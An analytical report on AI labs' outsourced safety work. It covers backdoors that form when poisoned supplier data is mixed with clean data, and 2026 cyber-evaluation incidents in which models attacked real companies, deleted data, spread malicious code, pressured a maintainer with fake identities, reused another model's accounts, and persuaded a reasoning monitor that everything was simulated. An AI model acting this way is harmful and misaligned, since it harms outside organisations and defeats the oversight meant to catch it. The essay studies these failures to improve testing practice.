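Poisoned data from a supplier may also pass a test of that batch alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that such data can have little effect by itself but create a backdoor once a lab adds clean data of a similar kind. In one experiment with a harmless hidden behaviour, a small model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the behaviour. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples, the model showed it in 72% of answers when the trigger was present and in none otherwise. In another experiment, the mixture raised the rate of misaligned answers under one particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the model behaved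 as usual under a normal one. The language models had at most eight billion parameters, so it's unclear how strong the effect would be in a leading lab's models.

This is a problem for a lab that buys data from several firms. It might test one supplier's batch by training a small model on it, see nothing wrong and accept it. An honest second supplier could then deliver the clean data that activates a backdoor in the first batch. The lab should therefore also test the mixture it will use. It could train one small model on everything and another on everything except one supplier's batch, then compare them. The comparison would probably reveal a general change in behaviour, but it would miss a backdoor unless the test questions happened to include something close to the trigger.

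## One evaluation firm shared by four labs

Irregular, a three-year-old security company based in Tel Aviv, tests how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In the first half of 2026, some of its test systems were mistakenly connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems. When Scale and Mercor ran into trouble, their customers mostly lost time and perhaps secrets, but Irregular's mistake also hurt organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

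### What went wrong

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Labs switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because they want to know what the model itself can do. Isolation from the internet is then the main protection for everyone outside the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the isolation failed. Anthropic told its Claude models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but machines in Irregular's test environment were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection. Irregular had also invented a target company whose name turned out to match a real website's address. When Claude had trouble reaching the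 simulated company, it attacked the real one.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also mistaken a real website for a fictional target with the same name. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside service, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

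| Lab | What its models got into | When the lab disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside organisations' systems, in four incidents from January onwards | 30 July (three incidents) and 9 September (the fourth) |
| OpenAI | A real website with the same name as a fictional target | 4 August |
| Meta | An outside service that Meta didn't name | 6 August |
| Google | Three companies' systems, in May | 18 September |

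The damage varied. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. In another, 15 outside systems ran malicious software that Claude had published. Google said that Gemini did no damage and stopped after working out that the systems belonged to real companies.

OpenAI's models also escaped from a sealed test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The Next Web counts this among Irregular's failures, but OpenAI says it was a separate incident.

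### Seven months before anyone noticed

Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed it until August. The first two victims Anthropic reached about the later incidents hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests on 23 July, only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier. It saw signs of internet access and stopped all such tests. It found three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Google learned of its own incidents at the end of the month, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

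Sharing a supplier therefore helped in one way, because one lab's discovery reached its competitors within days, though it could have reached them sooner. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the firm's usual turnaround as 48 to 72 hours, so another lab's entire test could have run on the faulty systems over that weekend. Nobody has reported that this happened, but a lab that finds this kind of fault should probably call the supplier the same day, before it knows exactly what happened.

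Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the runs that might have had internet access, and they overlooked a set that included this incident. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so METR helped to uncover the incident before its investigation had properly begun.

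Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge what its other models had done.

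The public learned of the incidents later than the labs did. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google already knew by then that it had, but felt that the incidents didn't require public disclosure. Before confirming them, Google had been "one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse", according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

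Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that, after Google's announcement, Irregular confirmed that all four labs had disclosed the same issue. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but that fits only some of them, since Anthropic's began in January. Irregular says it waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing its own report, out of respect for them. A supplier that works for several rivals will often feel obliged to keep each one's secrets, but this left everyone else not knowing for seven weeks how widespread the fault was.

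### Why four customers were no protection

Irregular tests models for four leading AI developers, which gives four sets of experts a chance to spot its mistakes but also means that one fault can affect several developers. Irregular told Martin that the incidents all came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and its network was the shared point of failure.

Anthropic wrote prompts that described the network and Irregular ran it, but nobody checked that the description was true. Trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment would have tested this in a few seconds. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described preventing internet access as a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

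Having four customers would have been an advantage if each lab had checked Irregular's setup independently. If each had a 50% chance of finding the open connection, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time, and the first to find it could have had Irregular fix it for everyone. But each lab might naturally have assumed that a firm its rivals trusted had got the basics right.

Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare incidents. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random review of 5% of the runs would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39% of all runs, or about 55,000.

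Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise the problem. Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring software raises alarms about expected behaviour. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

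An open connection is much easier to look for than an attack, because the connection was there before the model did anything, even in runs where the model behaved perfectly. Anthropic took roughly this approach in its second search, filtering first for signs of internet access and then checking what the model had done.

### Irregular's defence and Anthropic's change of mind

Irregular says the incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and in August it said it had "no current open issues". A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and the models didn't have to break out of one. Irregular also argues that the real website's security was so weak that most leading models could have got into it, and that the case therefore shows little about any particular model.

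Irregular's account of the cause is harder to accept as it stands. It traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, the one with the unlucky company name, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular can easily withdraw one bad scenario, while a fault in how it connects its machines could affect many of its tests. The two accounts are consistent only if Irregular means the incident it shared with other customers, not everything that happened to Anthropic.

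Anthropic's view was initially close to Irregular's. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took these statements at face value.

On 9 September it changed its mind. It now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing the task and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on. To test this, researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Claude Mythos 5, which was responsible for the most worrying incident, behaved much the same when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the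 history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the environment was real.

The other two models Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An unreleased research model stopped on its own once it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it kept going, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

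Anthropic's revised view is more convincing than the first, partly because it rests on experiments and partly because it's less flattering to Anthropic. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Irregular's fault made the incidents possible, and the models' behaviour determined how bad they were.

The change of mind also matters for how a lab checks its suppliers' work. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated, much the same mistake Anthropic made in July. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

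When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even a lab with the newer models still can't rely on their good behaviour to make up for a supplier's mistakes.

### Which tests stopped, and for how long

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon resumed the in-house ones, and by 31 August it had also resumed the external tests of unreleased models. The pause in external tests therefore lasted at most 39 days, compared with at least fifteen weeks for Meta's pause in work with Mercor. Anthropic also halted its riskier RL environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August, pending a manual review or a better classifier.

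Irregular paused the evaluations that had caused OpenAI's incident. According to Semafor's source, it also cut off internet access for every model it tests and didn't plan to restore access until it had a new way to contain them. OpenAI said it would continue the partnership, and Google said it had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures. As far as is publicly known, none of the four labs dropped Irregular.

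A lab with no launch planned during a five-week pause could postpone its tests rather than skip them, since Irregular normally delivers results within three days. It isn't public whether any lab released a model without the tests that Irregular would have done.

Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without letting another outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), test it first. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

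The reason AISI didn't test Mythos 5.1 isn't public. It may be related to the trouble that summer, since AISI had reported its own incident with Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, which might also explain it, but AISI had tested Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. METR, another outside evaluator, did test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic cited that testing in its own assessment.

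The loss could still matter. Ticong notes that AISI's earlier tests led Anthropic to improve its defences, and that an evaluator who sees a model only after launch can't help fix its safeguards beforehand. But there's no evidence that Mythos 5.1 has a weakness AISI would have found.

The internet cut-off at Irregular might also make its tests less informative for a while. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some scenarios lose realism without it. A model tested offline may look less dangerous than it is. The effect is probably small for the exercise with the unlucky name, because the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs anyway.

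### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

At the end of August, Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It says it also follows them in its own tests.

Cyber tests should have no internet access by default. They should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The model's access keys must stay outside the sandbox, and the partner must verify the setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. This rule alone would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular.

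Before the real test, the partner should run an escape test, in which the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People must supervise this closely, with the internet off and ideally inside a second sandbox. The test is a sensible precaution against more capable models, but finding an open connection wouldn't have required it.

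The partner must confirm that the challenge is solvable, because models that can't reach their target tend to look for another way to finish. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude went elsewhere after failing to reach the simulated company.

Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured and the model does have access, the claim is false and leaves unclear what the tester wanted, but the instruction still applies.

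A monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model exceeds those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

These rules address most of what went wrong, and several require few resources. But they also give small evaluation firms more work, some of it before every test, when the firms may have only two or three days to deliver results. If labs don't allow more time or pay more, evaluators will be tempted to rush the checks, much as labellers paid per label rush their work.

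The published list also doesn't include a way for the model to give up. In the January incident, which Anthropic disclosed nine days after the list, Claude attacked outsiders after trying and failing to abort its task. A command that ends the exercise and records the model's reason would be easy to add. Some models would probably give up too early, which would make them look less capable, but the evaluator could rerun those attempts.

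### The same kind of trouble at a government institute

AISI doesn't use Irregular's test environment for its own work, yet it had a similar problem in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AISI ran seven models on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

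The cause was different from Irregular's. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the models how they could and couldn't use the connection. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, but other runs went wrong even with correct instructions.

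AISI caught the problem much faster. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. Within an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The alarm was part of AISI's general security and wasn't designed to watch the tests, but it worked better than months of reviewing samples of transcripts. The misbehaviour at AISI may also have been easier to notice, since it occurred in 8% of runs, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 at Irregular.

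The AISI case also shows how sharing an evaluator can let one lab's model affect another's results. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another lab's model had left in public. AISI found that one model left messages offering to work with others, and that later models reused its accounts. If a model gets help from a competitor's model during a test, its score no longer measures what it can do alone. An evaluator can prevent this by cleaning up after every run and keeping each lab's tests apart.

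AISI has since started building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and says anyone who wants internet access for a test will have to justify it. It is also adding checks that tasks are solvable. These changes closely resemble Anthropic's rules for its partners, which suggests that both organisations found the same weak points.

Testing in-house doesn't remove the problem either. Anthropic reviewed its own recent evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none led to an attack on outside systems. It found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox to reach something off limits. METR said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. Faulty test environments are therefore not limited to Irregular, but this doesn't mean every evaluator has had similar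 incidents.

There's also disagreement about whether newer models will make such incidents rarer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why its successors behaved better. Anthropic favours better training as the explanation, while the other possibility is that the newer models are more aware of being tested. If the second explanation is right, a model that behaves well in a simulation might still attack a real company when an evaluator leaves the connection open.

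### How few evaluators there are

Irregular has raised $80 million and was worth $450 million in 2025, according to The Next Web, which argues that the real danger is the major labs' reliance on one small company to find out what their models can do in a cyberattack. Using more firms would have limited the number of labs that one mistake affected, but AISI's experience suggests that a second evaluator could easily have made a similar mistake.

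Labs have few alternatives to Irregular. 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, quotes Sundeep Bhimireddy, who runs the startup Von AI, as naming Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations with the technical ability to do this testing. Gray Swan, which attacks models before release to find their weaknesses, and AISI also do related work. But these organisations don't all run the same tests, so probably only some of them could take over a particular test at short notice.

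A new firm would take a long time to join the existing evaluators. It would need people who understand both hacking and AI, computers that can safely hold a dangerous model, and a lab willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Labs have good reasons to be choosy about which firms they trust with such a model, especially after 2026. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Semafor that even a firm that follows every best practice may find that "you probably need new best practices". Tougher standards should make each evaluator safer but may also keep new firms out.

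The shortage is especially clear at METR, which tests models and now also investigates what went wrong at other evaluators. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to examine all four of its incidents, and AISI said it intended to have METR review its own. If METR had to stop work for a few months, the labs would lose both an evaluator and the main outside investigator of the other evaluators.

METR's investigation should eventually provide the best independent account of the Anthropic incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. If the initial eight-week term began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it would have ended around early November, though METR and Anthropic can extend it. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings yet.

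METR's researchers have published a separate review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The review can't settle what happened in Irregular's test environment because they didn't examine the transcripts. Until METR reports, almost all the public evidence comes from the companies involved.

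## Doing the work in-house, buying it or giving it to AI

After the trouble at Irregular, a lab might want to stop using outside contractors for safety work. It could hire its own labellers and testers, or have an AI model do much of the work. Both options avoid some of the risks of using contractors but have risks of their own, and an option that works well for classifier labels can be unsuitable for evaluations.

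### When buying becomes risky

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. He considered the most important factor to be asset specificity, which is how much of an investment's value is lost if the buyer and seller stop working together. A labelling firm can use its laptops for any customer, but a month spent teaching its staff one lab's private definition of dangerous chemistry is worth almost nothing to anyone else.

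Many firms may bid for the work at first, but once one of them has trained its people, the lab can't easily replace it. Suppose 40 labellers each need 160 hours of training at $25 an hour, which comes to $160,000. The lab's experts spend another $40,000 worth of time on the training, and a delay while a new team learned would cost the lab $300,000. If switching meant paying all these costs, the current supplier could demand almost $500,000 extra before the lab did better by leaving, a problem economists call hold-up.

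The lab can also take advantage of the supplier's investment to push down the price. If the supplier paid for the training itself, it may accept less money to avoid wasting the $160,000. A supplier that expects this might train its staff for one week instead of four, and the lab would get worse labels without anyone breaking the contract. This is probably the bigger danger in safety work, because labs are usually much richer than their suppliers. No labelling firm is publicly known to have exploited a lab's dependence on it to demand a higher price. A lab can reduce the problem by paying for the training directly and keeping ownership of the guidelines and tools.

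Williamson also considered how often a firm needs the work and how predictable it is. A lab that changes its policy every week will find it hard to write a contract that covers every change, which favours employing people. If it needs a chemist for only ten days a year, employing one makes little sense. For example, an in-house team of 20 that works 36,000 hours a year for $2.4 million costs about $67 an hour when fully occupied. If a supplier charges $90 an hour and bills only for hours used, the in-house team is cheaper only if the lab can keep it busy more than about three-quarters of the time.

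This theory explains price and effort better than it explains leaks. Scale AI's customers could buy similar work elsewhere, but staying with Scale still carried a risk because of what Meta might learn, and they left for that reason. Buying is therefore riskiest when the work requires a lot of training that only one lab can use, or when it reveals something the lab needs to keep secret.

### What outsiders do better

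A lab that wanted three labellers in each of 50 languages, so that a majority could settle disagreements, would need 150 people, many of whom would have only a few hours of work a week. A supplier can split a Yoruba speaker's time among several customers, but a lab with an in-house team would probably leave some languages out. Leaving out African languages would be a bad way to save money, because some guard models are already much less accurate in them than in English.

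Some tests need rare skills. OpenAI used outsiders to assess several of GPT-5's abilities, including whether it could help plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. But hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee a good test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

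Outside evaluators also don't report to managers who want to launch the model. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In its review of the next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An employee could have reached the same view, but might have found it harder to publish.

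Independent testers can also admit that a reassuring result is weak. In October 2026 Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models. But the model also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, once writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. Argon also got close to the maximum score on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests can no longer set much of an upper limit on that ability. Evaluators need to keep building harder tests to keep their expertise current.

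### In-house teams fail too

xAI, the maker of Grok, employed its own data annotators, yet in September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of them, about a third of the team. Business Insider reported that xAI told them by email on a Friday evening and cut off their access to its systems the same day. The company said it wanted fewer generalists and ten times as many specialists. That may have been a sensible change, but 500 people took their knowledge of past decisions with them, just as they would have if a supplier had closed. No public evidence shows that a safeguard got worse as a result, and xAI hasn't said how many of the annotators did safety work.

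In-house data can leak too. In April 2026 Meta started the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. Most employees had to take part. TechSpot reported that by June, private conversations, transcriptions and information about people's performance had become visible across the company. Meta paused the programme and said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. One employee complained that the data "wasn't locked down as originally promised". The exposed data wasn't safety data, but the same mistake could expose a classifier's rules to thousands of people who don't need them.

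The most serious in-house failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when its models escaped from a sealed environment during the company's own testing and broke into systems at Hugging Face. About a thousand AI agents were involved, according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Testing in-house therefore didn't protect outsiders, and the harm was of the same kind as in the incidents at Irregular.

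More outside testing of finished models wouldn't have prevented it either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested the final version of a model, and the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but its point about timing is right. A company can also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

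Ordinary software errors can damage safety training even when no outside firm is involved. In spring 2026 Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, in a fraction of its runs. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in its own systems.

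### How AI took over much of the labelling

Replacing human safety labels with AI ones became well known through *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They asked a model to answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against written principles and rewrite them. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the less harmful one, again using written principles. The researchers used its choices to train a reward model.

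People still did a lot of the work. The feedback data contained about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, so more than two-fifths came from people. They also wrote the principles and tens of thousands of the harmful requests.

*RLAIF*, a 2023 Google study by Lee and colleagues, compared human and AI feedback more directly. Human raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI feedback, and 76% from the model trained on human feedback. The researchers also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. AI feedback was already useful for this task, even with models that are now old, though one experiment doesn't prove that it is generally safer.

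Anthropic takes the method further for its safety classifiers by having a model write the examples as well. The model uses the written policy to produce harmful and harmless conversations, along with variations in other languages and in the styles that attackers use. The lab usually doesn't need anyone to label the results, because it specified whether each example should be harmful or harmless. If the policy changes, the lab can generate a new set without retraining hundreds of workers.

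The results are good. In the 2025 paper on the first generation of classifiers, about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against a protected one. The second generation, published in 2026, flagged far less ordinary traffic, and red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. But one find is too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 36,000, which would be no better than the one in 53,000 found in the older design.

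Those red-teamers were people, and people also still have to decide what the policy should be, rule on hard cases and check whether a machine-written answer about chemistry would work. A developer that uses a model to translate examples into Swahili still needs Swahili speakers, because the translations won't include slang the model hasn't learned. AI replaces many routine labelling jobs, but the remaining jobs are harder, and an inexperienced supplier will struggle to fill them.

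### One model as writer, labeller and grader

If a lab uses one model to write the examples, label them and grade the finished classifier, a single flaw in that model can affect all three steps (a common-cause failure), even if the lab treats them as separate.

Suppose 1,000 real messages break a policy, and 50 of them use a code that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. The model leaves this code out of the classifier's training examples, so the classifier misses all 50. It also misses 10 of the other 950, for a total of 60 misses, or 6%. When the same model grades the classifier, it marks the 50 coded messages as harmless and counts only 10 misses in 950, so the lab sees a miss rate of about 1%.

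Generating more examples with the same model won't help much. The lab needs some examples from another source, such as red-teamers, users' reports or a different company's model. A random sample of 59 violations would very probably include the code at least once, as with spot checks of finished labels. But real violations are much harder to find than finished labels, and people who rely on the model's flags to find them will miss whatever the model misses.

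Using a second AI model is a partial solution, because two models from the same family or trained on similar data may share many blind spots. A lab can measure this by having people and both models grade the same difficult cases, then comparing which ones each model gets wrong. The overlap in their mistakes matters more than which model has the higher average score.

The lab also comes to depend on a particular version of the labelling model. A new version may apply the policy differently, causing much the same problem as label shift between suppliers. A lab that owns the model can keep the old version and run both on an overlap set, but a rented model can be changed or withdrawn by its seller, as happened to Perspective's users.

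A fault in a labelling model can also force the lab to recheck a lot of work at once. If the lab finds that the model has been deliberately mislabelling some subjects, it can't trust any of the data that model produced. Recording which model version made each label would reduce how much the lab has to recheck, just as an anonymous worker number does for human labels.

### Choosing for each kind of work

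The best option depends on the work as well as on the risk that worries the lab most.

| | Classifier labels | Feedback data | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | In-house or AI, since a supplier must see the rules | In-house or AI | In-house, or outsiders on the lab's machines |
| Expertise | Bought for rare subjects and languages | Bought for expert subjects; AI for simple choices | Outside specialists |
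| Speed of expansion | AI | AI | AI for running and grading tests; people for designing them, which is slow |
| Cost | AI for large volumes | AI for large volumes | In-house if testing is constant; bought if it is occasional |
| Independence | Useful mainly for checking the finished classifier | Useful mainly for checking the trained model | Outside only |
| Continuity | AI, if the lab keeps the labelling model | AI, on the same condition | In-house, with outsiders as a check |

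AI is much cheaper than people for labeling classifier data. A million labels at two minutes each would take people about 33,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $15 an hour. A model that reads 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per label would cost $5,000, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. A lab could spend a tenth of the saving on specialists who write difficult examples and check the results, and would probably get a better classifier. In-house staff should make the final rulings on the policy, which are the most secret part of the work and the hardest to recover after a supplier leaves.

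Feedback data is different because the lab sometimes wants to know what people prefer. A model can judge whether an answer breaks a rule against explaining how to make a bomb, but it is less clear whether it can judge if a reply would comfort a grieving teenager. If the judging model favours long answers, the model trained on its judgements will learn to write long answers. Buying human judgements of everyday conversations is fairly low-risk, since many suppliers can do the work with little special training. The lab does have to check that the judgements come from people, because some contractors secretly use chatbots.

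Independence matters much more for evaluations. A lab needs its own team because models change daily during development, and an outside firm can't restart every test each time. AI can help read the results, but Anthropic's experience with its own transcripts shows that an AI reviewer can overlook a serious incident or accept the tested model's excuses. Neither an in-house team nor an AI reviewer removes the conflict of interest when a company decides whether the model it wants to sell is safe. That makes outside evaluators worth keeping even if they cost more and usually find nothing.

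### METR inside Anthropic

Some evaluators now work inside the lab, where they get more information than ordinary outside testers, but are still employed by another organization. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

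Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

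METR was already carrying out an assessment inside Anthropic when the company announced this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders couldn't have made this estimate nearly as well from published test scores.

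But the public can't see much of the evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That right is much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement, perhaps because the assessment had begun two months before the announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

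A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's request seems reasonable, since concern about helping competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold information from a committee that promises confidentiality than from the public.

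Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper problem with relying on evaluators' private judgement. The science of measuring whether humans might lose control of AI is still immature, so auditors have no settled standards to check a company against. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same secret evidence, and nobody outside could tell who was right. Embedded evaluators are more useful when they also get evidence published.

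Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes METR sound more powerful than it is, because a bank can't tell its regulator to leave. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest. But it still needs the labs' permission to do its most valuable work, and it might hesitate to annoy a company that could withdraw that permission. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that this hasn't silenced it so far.

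### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme is more limited. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors.

Apollo will send six people for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers or the systems that control them, and will publish two reports. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's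 researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) reasonably says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

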